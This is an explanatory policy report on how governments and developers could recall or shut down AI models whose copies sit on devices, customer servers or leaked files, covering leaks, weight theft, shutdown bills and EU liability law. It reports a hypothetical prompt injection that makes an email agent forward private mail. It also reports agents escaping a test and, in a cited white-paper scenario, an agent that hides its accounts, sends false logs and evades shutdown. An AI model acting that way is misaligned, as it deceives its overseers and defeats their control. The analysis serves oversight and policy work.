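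Windows users have less choice. Notebookcheck counted nine AI components on Copilot+ PCs in August and found that users could remove only the image generator. Microsoft doesn't say whether a later update might reinstall it. In June, Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* described a similar option to remove Phi Silica, but only in a test version of Windows.

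A setting that reliably deletes the model helps with a recall, because a user who has removed a flawed model no longer needs the update. Tools that block updates but leave the model in place interfere with recalls. Companies that make deletion difficult encourage people to use these tools, so an easy way to delete the model would probably make recalls more effective and answer the complaints.

### What EU consumer law allows

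The EU's Digital Content Directive, adopted in 2019, limits how a company may change digital products that it supplies to consumers over a period of time. It covers products that people pay for and many that they get in exchange for personal data. Article 19 allows changes beyond those needed to keep the product as agreed only if the contract permits them and gives a valid reason. The company must also inform the consumer clearly and charge nothing extra for the change.

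If the change makes the product noticeably worse, the company has to give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The consumer loses this right if the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract. A company recalling a model for safety reasons could hardly offer to leave it in place, so it would have to accept some cancellations.

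Replacing a flawed model with a repaired one should be easier than removing it. The directive requires companies to supply any updates needed to keep a product as agreed, including security updates, and Article 19's conditions don't apply to those updates. Deleting a paid feature without replacing it looks much more like a change for the worse. Advance notice would then be a problem, because attackers could learn of the flaw before the company had fixed it.

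A model that comes with a phone may fall under a different law, the Sale of Goods Directive, which covers software that a product needs to perform its functions. That directive has no equivalent of Article 19. A buyer who lost an advertised AI feature could argue that the phone no longer matched the contract, and ask the seller for a repair, a replacement or a partial refund. The seller may be a shop that had nothing to do with the recall. Neither directive prevents a company from removing a dangerous model, but both could make removal expensive if millions of people had paid for the feature.

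### How much is at stake

Today's on-device models are small. Chrome's 4 GB file is about 1/250 the size of the largest openly available models, which take up around a terabyte. Google recommends Gemini Nano for tasks such as proofreading, suggesting replies and summarising documents. Apple's most capable on-device model in 2026 needs recent hardware such as an iPhone 17 Pro or iPhone Air, and Apple promotes it for more expressive voices and better dictation, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026).

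Recalling Gemini Nano would do little to prevent deliberate misuse. Someone who wanted help with a serious crime would have little reason to use a model on a phone or personal computer, because much stronger ones are available online. Google also offers a similar small model, Gemma 4, for anyone to download. 9to5Google reports that code written for Gemma 4 will also work with Gemini Nano 4, the version due on new flagship phones in 2026.

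Accidents are a better reason for a recall, because the same flaw could affect hundreds of millions of people. For now, such a flaw would usually cause misleading summaries or missed scams. A recall could make people less safe for a while if it also turned off Chrome's scam detection.

The risks will grow as these models start to act for their users. In June 2026, Apple gave app makers new tools for building agents and controlling when a model may use other software. Google planned to add tool use to its developer preview for Gemini Nano 4. If an app let the model read and send email, a hidden instruction in one message might make it forward private emails. The 24 million devices still running the old model after a week would be a serious problem in that case.

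An app's maker could act faster than the model's developer in that case. Apple suggests that apps fetch their instructions for the model from a server when they start, so that the maker can change them without releasing a new version. The maker could use the same method to switch off the email feature the next time each person opened the app. The flawed model would still be on the phone, but it could no longer send email through that app.

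## Leaked and stolen weights

A developer has no channel for updating a leaked copy of its model, whereas a phone company can usually update a model on a phone that someone else owns. Whoever downloads leaked weights gets an ordinary file, without the filters the developer runs on its own service, and can pass it on to anyone. RAND has warned that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

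### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who agreed not to use it commercially. Meta approved applicants case by case, CyberScoop reported. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there was no central server for Meta to shut off.

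By the next day, one user had finished the download and was running the smallest model in about 22 GB of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. Even if Meta had then taken down every public link, this user would still have had the model.

Meta sent takedown requests to sites where users had posted the model. One request, sent to GitHub on 20 March, concerned llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the weights (Meta, 2023). Other users had copied the repository, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 versions. The repository's owner then filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright didn't protect the material, and GitHub restored the repository. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* found no sign that Meta took the matter further.

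There is no report that Meta recovered any copy. In July 2023, it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so it had little reason to keep pursuing copies of the first.

### Miqu

In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. In most early tests, it at least matched Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly released model, and in one it beat every other model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately.

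Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked Miqu, VentureBeat reported. Miqu was an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2 so that the company could start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was compressed and watermarked.

Mistral seems to have done very little to contain the leak. Mensch commented on the file's download page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he didn't publicly demand that anyone remove it. This was a sensible reaction to losing an outdated model. Because Mistral knew the source, it could complain to the customer, but that didn't affect the copies other people had downloaded, and there is no report that Mistral got any of them back.

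### Thefts and near misses in 2026

Leading developers have had several security breaches in 2026, but none is known to have exposed a model's weights. This is limited evidence that no weights have been stolen, because an intelligence service that stole them would have no reason to announce it.

In April, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to several of its models, including Claude Mythos Preview. They had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had meant to limit that model to about 40 companies. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Fortune (2026) that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

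Anthropic cut the contractors off within 90 minutes of finding out. It could do so because they had only been sending questions to a model on someone else's servers. If they had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

In May, a group called TeamPCP stole about 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems were unaffected. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) doesn't list weights among the stolen material.

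On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room, and on 9 October the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers. Prosecutors charged the engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

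Source code and overheard conversations can help a rival build a similar model even without the weights, and the developer then has no copy of its own model to disable. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across documents, code and people's heads, and that some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation.

### Takedown notices

A takedown notice is the fastest legal tool because it doesn't need a judge. GitHub explains that under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a website isn't liable for infringing files its users upload as long as it follows the law's takedown rules. Most large sites therefore remove the file before any dispute over it is resolved.

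Takedown notices are powerful but easy to get wrong. After the source code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code leaked, the company had GitHub remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. It then narrowed its request to 96 because the first one had affected more accounts than intended.

A copyright takedown may not last if a user objects, as the owner of llama-dl did. The site then normally has to restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright holder sues. A developer that sued over leaked weights would have to persuade a court that copyright covers them, and the law on this is unsettled.

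The main obstacle to a copyright claim over leaked weights is that US copyright protects human creativity, whereas an automated process sets the weights. A developer could reply that its engineers selected the data and designed the training. It could also compare weights to compiled software, which copyright protects even though a machine produces it. The comparison seems weak, because a compiler translates a program that a person wrote and weights have no such source. Developers may also be reluctant to argue for broad copyright protection while defending their use of other people's books and articles as training data.

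A developer that lost such a case would find it harder to use notices against later leaks. It may therefore prefer to send notices, accept that a few users will object, and never test the question in court.

### Trade secrets and injunctions

Trade-secret law fits weights better than copyright law because it doesn't require creativity. In the US, a developer has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret and that their secrecy is valuable. It can then sue the person who leaked them and anyone who used them knowing where they came from. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order stolen material seized before the holder learns of the lawsuit.

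But there is no notice system for trade secrets, so a website has less reason to act before a court orders it to. The law also protects only what is still secret. Once thousands of strangers have downloaded a model, a judge may decide that it no longer qualifies, although the original leaker would still owe damages. A developer relying on this law has to act within days, and strangers had downloaded LLaMA within a day of the leak.

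With either kind of claim, a developer can ask for an injunction, a court order that tells a named party to delete the weights or stop running them. An injunction should work against a code-sharing site, a cloud company or a business that sells access to the stolen model, because each has an address where the developer can deliver the order and would lose money by ignoring it. A government might also be able to cut the power to a known host.

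If a person secretly keeps a copy of the weights on an offline drive at home, the developer doesn't know whom to sue and can't find the copy by searching the internet. Even if the developer learned the person's name, a California court could do little about a drive in a country where its orders aren't enforced.

Legal pressure can still reduce the harm by keeping a leaked model off popular sites and out of established companies' products. It works best on hobbyists and businesses. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service probably wouldn't publish the weights.

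### Marking each customer's copy

A developer that supplies weights to many customers can make each copy slightly different, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the customer that received it. Suppose it picks 20 small groups of weights and adjusts each group in one of two ways, neither of which noticeably affects the model's answers. This gives 2<sup>20</sup> patterns, or just over a million, and each customer gets its own. If a copy turns up online, the developer measures the 20 groups and looks up the pattern. A practical scheme would use far more groups, so that the pattern could survive some damage.

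Mistral still watermarks the weights it supplies to customers. Mensch mentioned the watermark in Miqu, but didn't explain whether Mistral had identified the customer from it or in some other way.

Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its weights and can make the mark harder to read. Even a readable mark identifies only the customer, not the employee who copied the file. If hackers stole an insurer's copy, the file would have the insurer's mark, and the insurer might have to prove that it hadn't leaked the model.

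Marking should deter people who have something to lose, such as an employee who might leak the model to impress strangers online or a customer tempted to resell it. It also gives customers a reason to guard their copies. It does little to deter an outside hacker, and it is useless against a thief who never lets the developer see the file.

### How many chips a thief needs

A thief also needs enough chips to hold the weights in memory. A model with *N* parameters stored in *b* bytes each needs at least *N* × *b* / *M* chips, rounded up, where *M* is the memory of each chip in bytes.

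A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 GB. With 80 GB of memory per chip, a thief would need at least 13 chips to hold the model, and more to run it, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Servers often have eight chips each, so the thief would probably use 16.

Compression lowers the minimum. Quantisation, the method used on the leaked copy of Miqu, stores each number less precisely, which usually reduces quality somewhat. Newer chips also have more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has up to 288 GB. The table shows the minimum for a model with one trillion parameters.

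| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 TB | 25 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 TB | 13 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 7 | 2 |

Renting the chips costs too much for most hobbyists but not for a criminal group. At $3 an hour per chip, 16 chips cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. If compression halves the number of chips and the price falls to $2, the monthly bill is under $12,000. Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Miqu's 70 billion parameters take up about 35 GB at half a byte each, so they fit on a single 80 GB chip.

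The need for hardware therefore does little to stop a determined thief from using a stolen model, but offering it to millions of people would still take a large data centre, which investigators could find.

Someone who rents 16 chips to run a stolen copy of a model looks like any other cloud customer. The cloud company could stop the copy in minutes, but only if it knew what the customer was running. Confidential computing, which developers can use to hide their weights from a customer, could also hide stolen weights from the cloud company.

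### How well developers protect their weights

Developers can do little after a leak, so most of their effort goes into preventing one. The usual standard is the five security levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each level is based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop. The study identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

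| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or don't target the developer specifically |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies in their top-priority operations |

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it aims to protect its more capable models against most non-state attackers, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It doesn't claim to stop states that specifically target it, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This goal is roughly equivalent to SL3, except that SL3 also covers insiders.

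Until May 2025, the exclusion of insiders applied only to highly sophisticated ones working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). The later wording excludes many of the employees best placed to take a copy. Miqu leaked through an employee, though one who worked for a customer rather than the developer.

Anthropic's August risk report said that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attacks, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that Fable 5, its public model, has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5 but more filters around it. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5's too.

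Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. For example, a second employee has to approve each request for access, and people with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Anthropic has also planned to use fake weights as decoys that set off an alarm when anyone accesses them.

Another control is to limit how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which makes large files slow to steal. Anthropic does this, and describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, copying out 2 terabytes would take about 23 days, giving staff that long to notice.

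Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 across the industry for models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons or that could automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't commit to reaching that level alone, arguing that if careful developers paused to improve their security, less careful ones would set the pace. The argument has some force for the industry as a whole, but other companies' vulnerability won't deter a state that wants Claude's weights.

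SL5 is still at the design stage. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it, since the threats include states with far more resources than a company's security team.

Anthropic expects theft of its model weights to become harder to prevent. It is running its models in more data centres, from providers whose security varies, and each is another place where someone could steal a copy. Theft may also become more attractive to people determined to have the model as Anthropic gets better at catching those who misuse Claude through the normal service or train rival models on its answers.

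## How shutdown bills and laws treat copies held by others

A law can order a developer to stop its model, but the order achieves little if copies have leaked or sit on someone else's machines. California's first shutdown bill left out copies that the developer didn't control. A bill before the US Congress is unclear about them, and the EU's AI Act lets officials give orders to some of those who hold such copies.

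### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047. Before training one of the most expensive models, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The enrolled text, the version that reached Governor Gavin Newsom, defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies.

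The limit was deliberate. An earlier draft had alarmed people who release weights publicly, because they can't switch off copies that strangers have downloaded. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it to make clear that they wouldn't have to. The same wording would have excused developers from having to shut down most copies they had sold or lost. Anthropic would have needed an off switch for its own service, but probably not for Bedrock, since Amazon controls the copies there.

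SB 1047 would also have required companies that run very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. But the requirement would have applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, and someone running a stolen copy on 16 chips would use far less.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't require a shutdown capability. A California Assembly committee noted in its analysis of a 2025 draft that the shutdown provision required only disclosure, so developers would not have to maintain the capability. The enacted law is more general and requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer could presumably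 comply while admitting that it had no way to shut down its customers' copies.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would bind

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9917, on 23 July. Who must comply with the bill does not depend on who developed the model, although Lieu's office describes it as a rule for developers in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

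A company has to meet three conditions. It must operate the model or a system that includes it. It must offer the model to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". And it must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

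Amazon would probably meet this test for Claude. It operates Claude on Bedrock as a hosted service for customers and probably earns well over $500 million a year from it. Officials could then send an order directly to Amazon instead of going through Anthropic as they did in June.

The bill might not cover a company that only sold weights. If the company delivered each model as a file and ran no service, its customers would operate the model, and handing over a file isn't much like hosting a service. Such a company could earn billions of dollars without having to maintain a shutdown switch. Few large developers work this way, though. Mistral and Cohere both sell private installations but also run their own services, so the bill would cover them if they earned enough.

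The customer usually wouldn't be covered either. An insurer that runs a model to process claims operates it, but the insurer's staff aren't third parties, and the insurer is unlikely to earn $500 million from the model.

The revenue condition may also exempt new models by accident. If officials counted each model separately, nobody would have had to maintain a switch for Fable 5 in 2026, because it came out in June and had earned nothing in 2025. Adding up the revenue from all of a company's covered models would make more sense, and is probably what the sponsors meant.

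The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix some of these problems when updating the bill's definitions. The Secretary would have to do this through the head of CISA, the national cybersecurity agency, within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. One factor to consider is "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The Secretary might use this factor either to cover companies that sell weights or to exempt them, since nothing in the bill indicates which is intended.

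### From the order to the audit

The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

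The Secretary could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, and a broad range of "loss-of-control" scenarios in which a model pursues a goal nobody intended. A dangerous flaw that hadn't yet led to any of these would not be enough.

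This is surprising, because the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu presents the bill partly as a response to the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, for which officials had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill probably wouldn't have authorised that order, because Amazon's researchers had shown what Fable 5 could be persuaded to reveal, but there was no report of deaths, large losses or a model out of control. The bill also may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which helped prompt it. It excludes anything that happens within "structured testing", and OpenAI was testing the agents when they got out. Officials could reply that the attack itself took place outside the test.

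A company that received an order would also have to do three things "as soon as practicable": preserve the weights and the records of what the model had been doing, notify the model's operators and users "to the extent practicable", and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to check that it had, for example by inspecting the site.

Because of the preservation rule, a shutdown under the bill would halt the model without deleting it. Investigators could study the model, and the company could restore it if the order turned out to be a mistake. But someone could also steal the preserved file or restart the model. It is unclear whether the bill's rule covers copies held by customers. A developer could perhaps keep one copy under heavy guard and ask everyone else to delete theirs, but a cautious lawyer might advise against requesting any deletions.

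The notification rule is useful even for outside copies. An insurer with its own installation is an "operator", so the developer would have to tell it about the order. To do that quickly, the developer would need an up-to-date list of everyone it had supplied, with a contact at each one. Lacking such a list could account for many of the hours lost in an emergency. However, the insurer wouldn't have to stop the model unless its contract required it.

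Breaking the law would cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it disobeyed an emergency order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

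### The bill applied to six copies

Suppose a developer earns billions of dollars from its own service and has also placed copies of its model with a cloud partner, an insurer, a government agency and phone owners, while another copy has leaked. The bill clearly covers the developer because of its own service. It is much less clear whether the developer would also have to be able to shut down the copies held by others.

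The federal bill requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". This could mean every copy of the developer's model, or only the copies that the developer operates. SB 1047 resolved this ambiguity by specifying copies that the developer controls, but the federal bill has no equivalent wording.

On the broad reading, the developer would need a remote switch or a short-term licence in every installation it sold, and it would be breaking the law as soon as a model leaked. If the insurer refused to stop its copy for 30 days after an order, the developer could face a penalty of up to $600 million. The Secretary would have to consider good-faith efforts when setting the amount, but that would do little to reassure a company deciding whether to sell installations.

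Courts seem more likely to accept the narrow reading, since nobody can maintain a technical capability over a stolen file. But if the duty covers only the developer's own servers, the bill gives the developer no reason to build a shutdown switch into the copies it hands over.

| Copy | Who would probably come under the bill | Could they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | Yes |
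| Cloud partner | The partner, if it earns enough from the technology | Yes |
| On-premises installation | The developer, but only on the broad reading | Only if it built in a switch or an expiring licence |
| Air-gapped system | Possibly a contractor that hosts the model for the agency | Yes, if the contractor runs the machines |
| Device | Possibly the company behind the operating system | For most devices, over days or months |
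| Leaked weights | The developer, but only on the broad reading | No |

The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use, but not military use. A large contractor that hosted an air-gapped model for the Pentagon might meet all three of the bill's conditions, and Homeland Security could then order it to halt the model while the Pentagon was using it in an operation. In March, the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having roughly this power. Homeland Security would be unlikely to use its power against the Pentagon without the president's approval, but the Pentagon would presumably still want an exemption before the bill passed.

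For models on phones, the training-cost threshold probably matters most, because a model small enough for a phone may well have cost less than $100 million to develop. Apple lets other companies' apps use its on-device model through a programmatic interface, so it might meet the condition on programmatic access, although one could argue that the phone's owner operates the model. Apple and Google also include these models with other products, so it is hard to determine how much they earn from them.

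No one able to stop the leaked copy would be legally required to do so. The thief almost certainly doesn't earn $500 million from it, so the duty wouldn't apply. A cloud company that had unknowingly rented chips to the thief could turn them off in minutes, but it wouldn't have to, because it provides the machines and doesn't offer the model to anyone. Officials would have to ask for the company's help or find another law that let them require it.

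### California tries again

In September 2026, Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch, which he had previously vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, CalMatters). The recitals of *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) mention AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat security protocols. The order gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes to state law, including a kill switch for frontier models that an independent organisation would test continually (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*).

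In their 18 November report, the experts recommended that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would also set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

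Regular testing is the best part of this plan. The federal bill provides for an audit after an order, when it would be too late to discover a broken switch. An independent tester could find the problem in advance, perhaps by having the developer cut off a small group of test accounts without warning and timing the cutoff.

Testing the switch on copies held by others would be harder. Amazon would have to take part in any test on Bedrock, and an insurer would have to let someone interrupt its claims department. If the legislature again limits the requirement to models that the developer controls, the tester might never look at these copies, and a developer could pass every test while dozens of its customers had copies that it couldn't stop.

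The proposed state power has a similar weakness. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. The threat of fines might persuade a company that refuses, but it wouldn't help with a company that is willing to contain the system but can't. California would also have limited power over those who hold copies elsewhere. It can easily deliver an order to Anthropic in San Francisco, but it would probably need help from other authorities to stop an installation in a Virginia data centre, and it can't give orders to the Pentagon.

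### Recalls under the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already gives officials some of these powers over general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission can request that a model's provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

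Of these three measures, only a recall is aimed at copies that customers already have. Restricting or withdrawing a model mainly prevents new customers from getting it. The Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return or shutdown, so a provider that contacted every customer, ended their licences and demanded that they delete their copies would arguably have carried out a recall, even if one customer ignored the demand.

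That definition was written for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a claims-processing tool, not for the general-purpose models inside them. It is a reasonable guide to what recalling a model means, but a provider could dispute how far it applies. The AI Kill Switch Act is stricter in one respect, because it would require the company to confirm that it had carried out the order and the government to check.

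The EU has a second route that doesn't depend on the developer. Under Article 79, if a national authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, it can order the relevant "operator" to correct, withdraw or recall the system. "Operator" includes deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, so an authority could give the order to the insurer itself. The authority sets the deadline, which can't be longer than 15 working days.

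This is a more sensible way to deal with a copy on the customer's own machines, because the customer is the one who can turn it off. Fifteen working days is slow for an emergency, but the authority can set a shorter period. The procedure applies to systems, not models, so if 50 companies had built products on the same flawed model, officials might have to deal with each one. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it doesn't count private individuals who use AI for personal reasons as deployers. The procedure therefore would not cover most air-gapped government copies or many leaked ones.

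California's AI Transparency Act already requires customers to stop using a system once the provider has revoked their licence over missing disclosures. Legislators could impose the same duty for a shutdown order, with a deadline of hours instead of days.

### Whom else the state could order

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describes a hypothetical case in which all the usual shutdown options fail. A developer licenses a model's weights to a mid-sized company, which fine-tunes them into an agent for commercial cyber operations. The company runs the agent in a colocation data centre, where many businesses rent space for their computers. The licence limits what the company may build, but the developer has no control over the agent or the machines it runs on.

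Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new login credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. It also sends the company false logs that show nothing wrong.

The AI Kill Switch Act would help little here. The agent's behaviour would surely count as a covered incident, but the company is too small for the bill to cover, and the building's owner only rents out space. Officials could send the developer an order. The developer would then have to preserve its own weights, call the company and report that it couldn't do anything else.

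Colgan and colleagues set out six steps that people could take against such an agent, starting with the least disruptive:

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the model | The agent hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
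| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines it doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and the building's operator | Someone misses a connection, or the legal power is doubtful |
| Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the machines running |

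The third step fails for most copies held by others, so officials would next ask the data centre's operator. A sensible operator would probably cooperate once officials had explained the danger, but it might worry about breaking its contract with the tenant. If it refused, the government could seek a court order. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route when private companies won't act, but a judge needs evidence, and the false logs in their example would make it harder to gather.

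A law could shorten this step by letting officials order whoever controls the machines, whom CSET's researchers would call the intervention owner, to act. It could also protect an operator that obeyed from being sued by its tenant. But officials could then switch off almost any business's computers. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, already find it dangerously unclear who would use the proposed kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A broader power would need clear answers to all three questions and a quick appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act's one-week reconsideration process might be a reasonable start, but a small company could go bankrupt in a week without its computers.

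### Why cutting the power would be slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut the electricity as a last resort, although people often assume the government could. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the rules for the US power grid don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

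They would also need to know which building to disconnect. A copy could be running in many places, most of them smaller and harder to notice than the data centres where developers train their models. Cutting power to a shared building would affect every other tenant, possibly including a hospital or an emergency service.

Disconnecting the right building might not stop the machines either. Data centres have batteries and generators for power cuts, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Officials would have to wait for the fuel to run out or send someone inside to turn off the generators. A person who could get inside could instead turn off the relevant servers without affecting other tenants.

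Cutting the power is therefore useful mainly when officials know where the copy is and can't get the operator's cooperation. Colgan and colleagues are considering a moderately dangerous agent on identifiable hardware. In a much worse emergency, they expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. They accept that cutting the power probably won't work at all if an agent can move to other machines faster than people can find it.

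Their main criticism is that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act deserves some of this criticism. It names the official who would give the order, the officials to consult and the court that would hear an appeal, but it doesn't name anyone who would have to turn off a copy on a customer's machines.

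## Who is legally responsible for a copy the developer cannot reach

If a copy on a customer's machines causes harm before anyone stops it, a court could hold the developer responsible for making the model, the customer for running it, or whoever had the power to stop it. In the EU and the US, product liability law starts with the maker, whether or not it still controls the copy. But that law mostly covers injuries and damaged property, so someone who loses only money usually has to seek compensation from the customer.

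### What "manufacturer's control" means in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, sets the EU's new rules for faulty products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

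Under the new directive, a product remains within the "manufacturer's control" as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, either itself or through someone else. Agreeing to another company's changes to the product also counts as control. So does supplying a component, which can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work. The definition doesn't mention an off switch, but the service that renews a model's expiring licence would probably qualify as a component.

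A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after it put the product on the market, unless the defect comes from something within its control, such as a bad update or a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. But a model's weights don't change by themselves, so most faults in them were there when the developer delivered the file. The developer can be liable for those faults even if it has had no contact with the copy since.

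Control matters more for security. If someone finds a new way to hijack a model two years after delivery, a developer that could have supplied a fix but didn't may be liable. If it supplied the fix and the customer never installed it, the developer wouldn't be liable for the missing update.

A customer that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it to commercial use, legally counts as a manufacturer too. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial if it makes the product more dangerous and changes its performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee. Fine-tuning a general model to approve loans might qualify. However, a modification the developer agreed to counts as within the developer's control, so a licence that expressly permits fine-tuning could leave the developer liable for the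 result.

Other people's mistakes also do little to reduce the developer's liability. If a defect injures someone partly because a customer ignored a warning, the victim can still claim the full amount from the developer. No contract can reduce what the developer owes the victim, and the liability normally lasts 10 years. A business that only uses a defective product isn't liable under the directive, so victims have to sue it under other laws and often have to prove that it was careless.

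### Who has to recall a model under the AI Act

The AI Act puts more of the responsibility on whoever adapts or uses a system. Under Article 20, the provider of a high-risk system that has reason to think the system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the organisations using it. The article doesn't require the provider to be able to switch the system off remotely, so a developer that couldn't reach a copy could probably comply by telling the customer to stop using it and explaining why. A customer that has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must also suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

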